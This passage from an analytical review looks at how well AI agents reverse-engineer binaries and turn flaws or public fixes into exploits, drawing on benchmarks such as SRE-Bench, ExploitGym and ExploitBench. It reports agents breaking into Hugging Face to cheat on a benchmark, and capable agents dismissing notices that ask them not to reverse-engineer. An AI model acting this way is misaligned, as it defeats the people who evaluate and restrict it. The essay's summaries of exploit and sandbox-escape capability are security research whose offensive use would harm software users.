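This joins two bytes into one number, so the agent can name the function something like `read_u16`. The other function, `FUN_00101390`, outputs one byte at a time until it reaches the count in its second argument, so it must print. The agent could then run capread in the debugger on an ordinary file and pause it after the first call. If the value is 12 for a 12-byte caption, the first two bytes of the file probably give the caption's length. The agent now knows roughly what a reader of the source knows, and can check whether the program compares that length with the size of the file.

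Restoring names in this way seems to help people understand a program, at least when they do it themselves. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied 24 novices and 24 experts as they analysed two programs of roughly 450 lines each, with a language model available for one of the two, chosen at random. Analysts who restored more names, types and comments by hand understood the programs better, but the researchers found no such link for the ones the model restored. People may learn about a program by working out what to call its parts, or skilled analysts may both rename more and understand more.

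Language models helped novices much more than experts. Basque and colleagues scored each person's written explanation out of 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent. Novices scored about 98% more per minute with a model than without one, while the experts' rate did not change significantly. People also worked through standard algorithms up to 2.4 times as fast with a model, but the models sometimes misled experts who were looking for vulnerabilities. These results may not apply to today's agents, because the models were from GPT-4o's generation and answered questions about the code without running any tools.

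### Tests on small programs

Agents can do well on tiny compiled programs. David and Gervais generated 12 programs of 17 to 54 lines, each of which accepts only a certain password, serial number or file. The agents had five minutes and three tries to find an accepted input. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 11 programs, Claude Opus 4.7 on seven and Kimi K2 on five. On eight public exercises, they solved only three, two and one respectively, even though solutions to some may be online.

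*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 432 binaries made from 48 encryption algorithms. The agents had to identify the algorithm, extract the secret key, rewrite the program in Python and find the input that the original accepts. The best of eight models, GPT-5.4, averaged 64 points out of 100, while a team of three human experts averaged 92 on 48 of the hardest binaries. The comparison favors the model because its average includes easier binaries, but it also favors the experts because they had up to two hours for each binary and could look things up online.

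The models relied heavily on familiar clues. Many encryption algorithms contain distinctive tables of numbers, and when a binary stored these in disguised form, the models became much worse at naming the algorithm. They tended to guess a famous one. For example, GPT-5.4 mini gave AES as a wrong answer 306 times.

They also had trouble with the debugger. In successful attempts they usually used it briefly to confirm a particular guess, but in failed ones they often kept stepping through low-level details without getting closer to an answer. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that the agent was already lost, rather than a problem caused by the debugger.

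Success on small programs is weak evidence of success on larger ones. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 tiny programs but fully solved only 3.8% of the binaries in SRE-Bench, a much more realistic test.

### Larger private programs

SRE-Bench is the benchmark that Spence and colleagues built from their 19 private programs. It took specialists more than 5,000 hours to write these programs and the systems that grade the answers. The programs average about 16,900 lines, and there are five kinds, each with its own task:

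- For a network program, the agent must work out a private, encrypted protocol and write software that can talk to a live server.
- For a game, it must trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in ordinary play.
- For a file compressor, it must write the matching decompressor, which the binary does not contain.
- For a harmless imitation of malware, it must write a tool that removes the program's effects and leaves the user's own data alone.
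- For the firmware of an imaginary device, it must gain more and more control over an emulated copy.

The 262 binaries are different builds of these programs. Each of the 16 non-firmware programs has eight ordinary builds, one for every combination of optimised or not, stripped or not, and statically linked or not. Another eight builds of each have protection against analysis. The three firmware programs have two builds each. Every binary has six tasks for the agent, each checked automatically for completion.

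Before the real tests, the team had agents look for ways to score points without analysing the program. One agent found a hidden behaviour by searching the binary for readable text, which in an early build still included the behaviour's internal name. The team removed the name and added a check that rejects any build with a similar leak.

Eight models then took the test in the same simple scaffold, with their developers' safeguards on and a limit of 500 steps and six hours per binary.

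| Model | Binaries graded | Fully solved | Share of graded | Share of all 262 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 82.3% | 56.9% | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31.5% | 30.5% | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 26.9% | 22.9% | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 12.2% | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 3.8% | 3.8% | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.8% | $0.50 |
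| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.8% | $13.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | $26.60 |

The share of graded binaries that Astra solved overstates how useful it was in practice. Its safeguards often stopped it, and it produced a gradable answer for only 181 of the 262 binaries. It fully solved 57% of all 262. Vals AI's public results page for the benchmark, *SRE Bench* (2026), counts missing answers as zero. Vals AI also notes that nearly every attempt used a disassembler and a decompiler, whatever the model's score, so access to tools does not explain the differences in score.

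In separate tests of five models without safeguards or spending caps, Astra's success rate was 88.0% for a single attempt (pass@1) and 99.2% when one success in four attempts was enough (pass@4). For 69 of the 262 binaries, some of its four attempts succeeded and others failed. The grader had the answers and could identify the successful attempts, but an analyst with an unknown program would have to choose between them without the answers.

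The other models in this test also did better than the table might suggest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% at pass@1, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 55.8%, compared with 31.5% of graded binaries under the public limits. Safeguards and caps may not explain all of Sol's gain, because the models also used their developers' own scaffolds. On a medium reasoning setting, Sol's pass@1 fell to 5.8%.

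Sol's results varied greatly with the kind of program. It fully solved 88% to 100% of its attempts at network programs and compressors, depending on the programming language, but only 2% to 25% of its attempts at games. Astra fully solved 36% to 91% of its attempts at games. Of the five kinds of task, the games are probably the closest to a search for vulnerabilities, because the agent has to find rare conditions that may depend on several parts of the program. But SRE-Bench has no tasks that involve finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, so its scores measure only the work that comes before that.

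### Missing names and deliberate protection

Stripping names from a program mostly hurts weak models. On ordinary builds without names, the four weakest models in the table lost 50% to 71% of their score, while Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 lost 10% to 15% and Astra lost nothing. Models therefore seem to depend less on the words left in a program as they improve. Similarly, optimisation made almost no difference to the four strongest models but lowered the others' scores by 17% to 41%.

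Developers can also deliberately make a binary hard to analyse. SRE-Bench uses 44 custom protective mechanisms, combined in eight ways. Some keep the program encrypted in memory and decrypt each small part only when it is about to run, so a snapshot of memory reveals little. Others make the decryption key depend on whether a debugger is attached. If one is, the program computes the wrong key and fails without a useful error message. This is harder to bypass than an ordinary debugger check, which an analyst could simply delete.

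Protecting the binaries stopped most of the models. On the same kind of build, it cut Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Every other model except Astra scored 0.33 or lower. Astra lost only 0.10 points, though each point cost it about 1.5 times as much as on unprotected binaries.

Protection had less effect on the models without spending caps. Sol fully solved 64% of its attempts at unprotected binaries and 44% to 50% of its attempts at protected ones, depending on the type of protection. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 fully solved 54% of its unprotected attempts and 50% to 53% of its protected ones. Protection may therefore work partly by using up an agent's budget, and so offer less security against an attacker who can afford to keep going.

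The team also put notices in the binaries to ask AI systems not to reverse-engineer them. Capable agents dismissed the notices in one step. In one setting, the notice even helped an agent find the protected code.

### How much does it help to recognise a program?

A binary built from an open-source project may contain code that the model saw in training. To find out how much this matters, Spence and colleagues gave two models the same compression task with three programs: a small private compressor of about 1,100 lines, a version of the public program gzip with about 200 lines changed, and SRE-Bench's own large private compressor. Each program came in the same eight unprotected builds.

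| Program | Model | Builds fully solved | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 min |
| Small private | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7.0 min |
| Altered gzip | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 min |
| Altered gzip | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 min |
| Large private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 min |
| Large private | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97.4 min |

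Both models recovered the altered gzip every time, in about ten minutes and for $2 to $3. The large private compressor cost 9 to 14 times as much as gzip and 15 to 35 times as much as the small private compressor. Spence and colleagues summarise the difference as 10 to 30 times the cost and time. They conclude that a large program made mostly of public code can be as easy as a small private one, because a model can recognise the public code and skip much of the analysis.

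The small compressor's source was also secret, yet it was the easiest of the three programs to analyse. The models had real trouble only with the program that was both large and unfamiliar.

The test doesn't show how much of that trouble came from unfamiliarity. The large compressor combines six modified compression algorithms with its own error correction, so it may be more complicated than gzip. Separating the effects of unfamiliarity and complexity would require a public program as complicated as the private one, which the test didn't include. The test also covered only one type of program and two models.

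Even so, the result matters for anyone who has only the binary of an open-source program. An agent that recognises capread could help the buyer of the router that contains it by concentrating on what the manufacturer changed. Shipping only machine code therefore does little to hide a few hundred altered lines. But the agent might also describe the public version it remembers and overlook the changes, much as the models in CREBench mistook unfamiliar ciphers for AES.

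### The same apps with and without source

In *MobileCyBench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on 13 open-source Android apps with between 10,000 and more than 10 million downloads. In half of the runs, the agent had only a copy of the app's installation package that a tool had obfuscated, or made harder to read. In the other half, it also had the source code.

The agents attacked each app from another app on the same phone and, in all but one case, from an ordinary account on the app's server. Each agent had two two-hour tries at each combination. Hidden checks recorded whether the agent had broken one of the app's security rules.

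Without the source code, the agents succeeded in 36 of 125 combinations of agent, app and type of attack (28.8%). With it, they succeeded in 41 of 125 (32.8%). The number of distinct flaws they found rose from 12 to 17, a larger proportional increase. Ten flaws turned up with both kinds of access, seven only with the source and two only without it.

The number of distinct flaws found is probably a better measure than the success rate of how much source code helps. An agent succeeds as soon as it breaks one rule, so it scores no more for finding a difficult flaw than an easy one. Three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. The rise in the success rate is also small enough to be partly chance, particularly as all five agents attacked the same 13 apps. The agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 each had the same success rate with and without the source.

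The comparison may understate how much secrecy could help a private app, because all 13 apps are open source and the models may have seen their code in training. If they had, an agent with only the package could have been in much the same position as one working on the altered gzip. Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when an agent can't look at the public source during the attack, but they didn't test apps whose source was never public.

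### When the agent can only run the program

The ProgramBench tasks are even stricter, because the agent may run the program but may not examine its code. No model fully rebuilt a program in the original tests. GPT-5.5 did little better in later tests, and *SpecFirst* reports that even models like it can fully rebuild under 1% of the programs.

A typical program has 770 tests, and the agent has to pass them all. In the original evaluation, models did best on small command-line tools and worst on large systems such as FFmpeg.

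Agents often fail because they learn too little about the program or forget what they have learned. In one run, GPT-5.5 was rebuilding gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates. It found the full list of function groups early on but never returned to six of them, so it failed 126 tests. *SpecFirst* reduces this problem by having one agent explore the program and write a detailed description before another agent writes any code. This raised the share of tests passed by between 6.9% and 21.3% across four models.

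Samway, D'souza and colleagues (October 2026) reported a similar result for teams of GPT-5.6 agents in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. The teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Extra agents helped most when they explored the program before the lead agent started writing. Samway and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of discovering what the program does, a task several agents can work on at once.

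Familiarity evidently helps much less here than it did with gzip. The ProgramBench programs are public and many are popular, yet the models could not reproduce them. When Yang and colleagues also required the models to use a different language from the original, which should make remembered code less useful, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did worse, but all three GPT models improved. Familiarity may have helped more with gzip because an agent with a decompiler can check what it remembers against the code, while an agent that can only run the program has to test its memory one input at a time.

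### Does closing the source protect a project?

If agents find more flaws with the source code, a project might protect its users by no longer publishing it. The experiments offer some support for this. Agents found five more flaws in the Android apps when they had the source, and they spent much more time and money on the large private compressor than on gzip. Protection against analysis also stopped most of the models in SRE-Bench, and publishing a program's source gives attackers a readable copy without that protection.

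Closing the source could also give the owner an advantage, because the owner can still run agents on the full source while an attacker has to work from the binary. In an open project, both start with the same code. If the owner of a closed project searches thoroughly and fixes the flaws it finds, it may stay ahead of attackers who use equally good models.

The advantage could be larger for software that runs only on the owner's servers, because attackers have no binary to decompile. ProgramBench shows how hard it is to reconstruct a program from the outside, but an attacker needs to find only one flaw, not rebuild the whole program. In the Android tests, all five agents broke the rules of two of the 12 apps they attacked through a server account, even without the source. The server software was not truly secret in those tests either, so they don't show how an agent would do against a private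 service.

The main objection to closing a project that is already open is that people still have their copies of the code, including the copies models learned from. Until the maintainers have rewritten much of the program, its binary will resemble the altered gzip more than the private compressor. The old code may also contain the flaws that matter most. The OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic's model found had been in public code for 27 years, and closing the project the year before would not have made it harder to find.

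A closed project also loses outside help. AISLE found its twelve OpenSSL zero-days in public code, and Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects that had not paid for the work. A company can replace some of this help by paying for its own searches, but volunteer maintainers may not have the money. Closing the source is a poor choice for a library such as capread, because other developers need the code to adapt it, check it and repair their own copies.

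Compilation also offers less protection than it used to. Carlini and colleagues had already used their model to find vulnerabilities in closed-source programs by reconstructing the source. In SRE-Bench, Astra solved most of the binaries it did not refuse to work on, and did so at a lower cost than weaker models' failed attempts. But attackers may not be able to use Astra without its safeguards, and the cheaper models are still far behind: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fully solved only two of the 262 binaries. For now, closing the source may still protect programs from attackers who have only models like that.

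Withholding source code does not guarantee that software is safe from attack. Spence and colleagues report that 46.5% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws came from vendors that do not release source code. This figure doesn't show that closed software is more dangerous than open software, because it doesn't account for how widely each kind is used or how attractive it is to attackers.

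None of these studies ran a fair test, which would follow similar projects for several years, some of which had closed their source, and count the flaws that attackers and defenders found in each. The evidence so far suggests that secrecy is most useful to a company with a large program that was never public, runs only on the company's servers, and is regularly searched for flaws by people the company pays. A volunteer project with years of public code would gain little by closing its source and would lose many of the people who now find its flaws.

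## Can they turn a flaw or a public fix into a working attack?

The strongest agents can build working attacks, but so far only for a minority of the flaws researchers have given them, and standard defences stop many of those attacks. A public fix makes building an attack faster. In tests on recent Firefox fixes, the best model built its first exploit in under an hour, long before most users would have received the update.

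An attacker has to locate a flaw, trigger it and control its effect. In capread, locating the flaw means noticing that nothing compares the number in the file with the caption's length. Triggering it means creating a file that makes the program read the wrong memory. Controlling its effect means reliably extracting another visitor's password from that memory when most of the neighbouring bytes are worthless.

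A sanitizer confirms that an agent has triggered a memory error but shows little about what an attacker could do with it. Some flaws give an attacker almost no control. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine, but no one has shown that it lets them take the machine over. Operating systems and browsers also have layers of defences designed to stop attackers from turning a crash into something worse.

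### From a crash to control

Stronger models have a larger advantage in using flaws to control a program than in triggering crashes. Carlini and colleagues tested models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source repositories and graded crashes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. At the two lowest tiers, Mythos Preview caused only about twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 only once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

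Ten programs with every available fix installed still had a flaw that could lead to control. Ten out of 7,000 is not a success rate, though, because most entry points probably have no such flaw.

The gap was larger in the Firefox comparison. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites, and Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn these flaws into exploits, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a re-run, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

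These figures count attempts, so a few easily exploited flaws could account for many of the 181. The target was a test program that imitates one Firefox process without the browser's sandbox or its other outer defences. An attacker would need more flaws to reach the rest of a user's computer. Carlini and colleagues report that the model also built complete browser attacks that escaped the sandbox. The flaws they used had no fix at the time of writing, so the team withheld the details and outsiders could not check the claim.

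Linux is the clearest case of defences working. Mythos Preview found memory errors in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and an attacker could trigger many of them over a network. After several thousand scans, it had failed to exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defences.

Mythos Preview did better when it started from an ordinary user's account on the machine. A single kernel flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading some protected memory or writing to it. The kernel places its code and data at random addresses, so an attacker who can write to memory may not know what they are overwriting. In nearly a dozen cases, the model combined two to four flaws to give the ordinary user full control of the machine.

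Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences which only make an attack tedious may lose much of their value, because agents can get through those steps quickly and cheaply. They expect defences that create a hard barrier, such as randomised memory addresses, to last.

Trying to build an exploit can also correct a wrong judgement about a flaw. Anthropic's model found a flaw in FreeBSD and, without human help, wrote an exploit that gave full control of the server to someone with no account on it. The exploit worked because a standard compiler defence didn't cover the affected function. Researchers or maintainers judging the flaw from the source code alone might have assumed that the defence would block any attack, and so underestimated the flaw's severity.

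### ExploitGym and ExploitBench

Two benchmarks from May 2026 test control separately from discovery. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept that triggers it, but not the fix, and had to produce a working attack.

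To succeed, the agent had to obtain a secret value that only unauthorised code running on the target could reach. A second agent then judged whether the first had used the intended flaw. Each model had one two-hour attempt per flaw, with common defences turned off. Its developer's safeguards were also disabled where an approved research programme allowed this. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and repeated every task a model had solved.

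| Model | Solved, of 898 | Programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

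The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's successes and 82% of GPT-5.5's. In one attack, GPT-5.4 started with a V8 crash that occurred only in a debug build and ended up running its own code in the normal build, but it could not do so with the defences back on. Some exploits that still worked with the defences on had overcome randomised memory addresses, one of the barriers that Carlini and colleagues expect to last.

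GPT-5.5 solved more of the kernel tasks than Mythos Preview, both without defences (22 against 12) and with them (8 against 3). Counting tasks outside the kernel, both models solved 91 of the same tasks, and each solved some that no other model did, so an attacker with access to several models could exploit more flaws than with any one of them.

The agents also obtained the secret value in many runs that Wang and colleagues did not count. Mythos Preview obtained it on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210, often through a different flaw from the one it was given. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it decided that the given flaw was a dead end and searched the program for another. In those runs, it located, triggered and controlled a flaw on its own.

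More time would have raised the best score. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. All the runs together solved 239 of the 898 tasks. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows how many of the tasks have a solution.

Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials itself. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the results, states that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. A Claude agent was the only judge of these trials. In a check of 58 runs from the study, 28 exploits had used an unrelated flaw, and the Claude judge wrongly accepted two of them, so the count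 of 157 may be a few too high. An error of that size would not close the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

The other benchmark, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), shows where agents get stuck. It divides the path from a known flaw to a complete attack into 16 steps, each with an automatic check that uses fresh random values so that a memorised answer doesn't pass. It covers 41 V8 flaws, with all of V8's defences left on. The agent received the fix but no proof of concept, and had 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one tool call. The results below combine the best of three runs.

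| Model | Ran the changed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the V8 sandbox | Gained control beyond it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
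| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model could find the flawed code when given the fix. The weaker models struggled to trigger the flaw or gain any control from it. The better public models could do both, but they almost never got past the V8 sandbox, which separates the memory a website's code can use from the rest of the process. Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on about half of the flaws, and when it did, it usually went on to run its own code.

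Lee and Brumley doubt that the other models ran out of turns, because their runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. The scaffold mattered a little, as GPT-5.5 completed the attack on one flaw in OpenAI's own command-line tool. Reminders during the run raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control from 13 to 22 but halved Gemini's from 16 to 8. Counting runs with and without reminders, Cheng and colleagues put Mythos Preview's total at 21 of the 41.

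Some of the 41 flaws have well-known public exploits, so a model might have remembered one. That doesn't explain at least one case, in which Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the plan Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex.

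With defences on, Mythos Preview solved 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% of those in ExploitGym. ExploitBench's flaws come from a tracker of V8 exploits, and its agents had the fix, three runs and no time limit. ExploitGym includes many crashes found by a fuzzer, which are often less useful to an attacker, and its agents had one two-hour attempt without the fix. So neither percentage is the chance that an agent can exploit a randomly chosen flaw.

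Both sets of scores also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the models that did best on compiled programs. New ExploitGym scores will need particular care because, according to the security company GRC, OpenAI's agents have since broken into the hosting site Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat on ExploitGym.

### What a public fix gives away

A fix usually shows where the flaw is and what causes it, as capread's one-line repair does. Many fixes also come with a test to catch the flaw if it returns, and that test may contain an input that triggers it. Anyone with both versions of the program can also check a guess, because an input that exploits the repaired flaw should work on the old version and fail on the new one.

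An attacker still has to turn a flaw into control of a machine. In the first test of this, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, starting from little more than each flaw's public ID number and its fix. At least 21 of the 100 flaws therefore let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. Nobody tested whether the model was right to reject the other 60.

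Of the two exploits Anthropic documented, one cost under $1,000 and the other under $2,000, and each took a day or less. Contamination may have helped with some of the others. In a few cases, the model referred to published explanations of how to exploit the flaw.

In June 2026 news outlets reported that Mythos Preview could turn new fixes into exploits within hours. Their source was *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). The team tested six models on 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, all public for at least 90 days. The models saw the changed source code and ran both the old and new versions, but the team removed the accompanying tests, which a real attacker might have had.

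Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It then turned eight of them into exploits, the first in just under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced 11 proofs of concept but only two exploits. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. In 50 further attempts to trigger each flaw, it succeeded every time on seven flaws, and Opus 4.8 on one.

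The study's figure of $2,000 per exploit comes from a second test, on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, rather than from Firefox or any other open-source program. The models had only the old and new binaries, decompiled code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's public notices. Mythos Preview crashed the kernel with 18 of the flaws and took full control with eight, for $15,700 in all, or about $1,960 each. No other model took full control with any of them. The models probably hadn't seen the flaws in training, because Microsoft fixed all 21 after their training data ended. Mythos Preview evidently didn't need source code to exploit a public fix, although the people who prepared the decompiled code in advance could have made up for some of what was missing.

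There is good evidence that turning a fix into a working exploit, which used to take experts weeks, can now take hours. Xiao and colleagues go further and conclude that one person could now turn a month's fixes into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise, but their results don't support a claim this strong. More than half of the fixes in each test did not yield an exploit, and specialists had built the test environment. The Firefox exploits took 12 hours, and the reported times are the fastest of three attempts. The Firefox target was again the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser.

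### The exposure window

An exploit for a repaired flaw is useful only against people who have not installed the repair. Their exposure, in days, is

exposure = installation date − (date the fix became public + time needed to write an exploit)

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose that a fix becomes public on day 0, the release that contains it comes out on day 18, and a user installs it on day 20. If the attacker needs 30 days to write an exploit, the user is never exposed. If the attacker needs one day, the user is exposed for 19 days without having been slow about anything.

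The dates depend on how a project publishes its fixes. The table compares a flaw that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, Microsoft's February 2026 monthly update, and the planned schedule for flaws in the programming language PHP. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced the PHP schedule from the security company Wiz.

| | Firefox 148 | Windows | PHP (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix becomes public | About February 6 | February 10 | October 21 |
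| Users can install it | February 24 | February 10 | October 21 |
| Advisory | February 24 | February 10 | October 21 |
| Installation | When the user restarts Firefox | 90% of managed machines offered it by February 17, forced restart on February 21 | When each website's owner updates |

In the Firefox case, attackers could have read the fix 18 days before the release and the advisory, the notice that tells users which versions are vulnerable. Until then, users could only wait. The median delay for the 18 Firefox fixes was 19 days. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case. It downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart. Mozilla has since moved its minor releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

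Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the fix and the update reach the public together, and the remaining delay is in installation. The dates in the table assume that companies install updates automatically through Windows Autopatch, which Xiao and colleagues consider relatively fast.

The PHP schedule kept the flaws and the fix private until the release, so users could have updated as soon as attackers could read the fix. But every PHP site would have remained vulnerable for 58 days after Wiz reported the flaws on August 24, and anyone else who found them in that time could have exploited them. This risk grows as more people search the same code with agents.

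Older attacks usually left defenders more time. WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 repaired flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. Even if agents write exploits faster, they may not shorten the rest of an attack, in which the attacker must find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

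### Fixes that do not reach a release

A publicly fixed flaw can stay open to attack indefinitely if the fix never reaches the version people use. Open-source developers usually work on a main branch, the copy of the code that will become the next version, and keep separate branches for released versions. After fixing a flaw on the main branch, a maintainer has to copy the fix to each supported release, a step called backporting.

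Maintainers sometimes fail to backport a fix even when they know that it fixes a vulnerability. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security described the problem in an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. Backporting is largely manual, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Small teams may never automate it, and others have a label for fixes that need backporting but forget to use it. In the most severe cases Nisimi found, the note on the change often included a security advisory number, so an outsider could easily recognise the change as a security fix.

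A user who installs every release promptly is still vulnerable, and anyone can learn how to find the flaw from the project's public history. Nisimi told Bressers that his automated scans have found thousands of security fixes missing from releases. That is his own count, and some of the fixes may concern code that the released version doesn't contain. A maintainer can easily check for the problem by comparing the project's security fixes with its latest release.

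Agents may not need a finished fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that in August 2026, within about ten minutes of maintainers sharing a patch for discussion, his website was receiving requests that tested for that type of flaw (quoted in Willison, 2026). The maintainers would normally spend a few days on the patch and release it within a week or two. Madhavapeddy took the requests as a sign that automated systems were watching public repositories.

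He then tried it himself and found that his own agents could work out how to exploit the flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about, and that he could have done so well before the public patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes his conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems. Projects usually rely on an embargo, in which the people who know about a flaw keep it private until the release. If a rumour is enough to find the flaw, the embargo fails as soon as anybody hints at it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his remedy as faster fixes and releases.

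The requests to his website are weak evidence. Scanners constantly test websites for common flaws, so the ten-minute timing could be a coincidence, and there is no evidence that an agent sent the requests or that they succeeded. His own experiment is stronger evidence, although an OCaml maintainer can learn more from a hint than most attackers could. Its result also agrees with Anthropic's tests on published fixes. Embargoes are still useful when nothing leaks, because an attacker without a hint has to search the whole project. They work poorly for projects that discuss and test their fixes in public, and disclosure deadlines have to account for that.

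### Are real attacks coming sooner?

Attackers seem to be exploiting flaws sooner. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026. Among flaws with a confirmed attack, the median time from disclosure to the first attack was 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of disclosure.

Agents did not necessarily cause the drop of a third. Defenders may now notice attacks sooner, which would shorten the measured time even if attackers had not changed. About 23% of the exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day of disclosure, too early for most of those attackers to have learned of the flaw from an advisory. Some may have read a fix published before the advisory, as in the Firefox case, and others must have found the flaw independently.

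Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after the flaw was disclosed, and one in a program called Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. News reports tend to pick the fastest cases, so these two examples don't show how common such fast attacks are.

Most flaws that agents find have not led to known attacks. VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the same six months and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate for all vulnerabilities. For Project Glasswing, it counted one confirmed attack among 126 published entries. Attackers may not need these flaws while so many older ones remain unrepaired. The counts also include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

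A better test of whether agents are speeding up attacks would compare attacks in the first few days after each public fix, before and after capable models became available. VulnCheck measures its median from disclosure, so it misses any head start an attacker gained from an earlier public fix. It also combines flaws that attackers learned about from a fix with flaws they already knew about. The figures are consistent with agents helping attackers, but other causes could also explain them.

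## What can be measured without building an attack?

Researchers can test most of the steps leading up to an attack without asking an agent to build one. An agent that finds a flaw can submit a file name or an explanation, and an agent that repairs it can submit a patch. Only testing the last stage, gaining control of a program, requires an exploit.

The table lists six kinds of test for capread, the caption printer with the missing length check. The rows run from the test whose answer would help an attacker least to the one whose answer would help most.

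| Task | What the agent hands in for capread | How the grader checks it | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the flaw | The name of the file that contains the parser | Compares it with the files that the real fix changed | Whether the agent knows what is wrong there |
| Explain the flaw | A statement that nothing compares the number with the caption's length | Compares it with a reference explanation | Whether the agent could trigger the flaw |
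| Reach a chosen branch | A caption file that sends capread down one path, such as the path for an empty caption | Runs the file and records the path | Whether the agent would notice a flaw |
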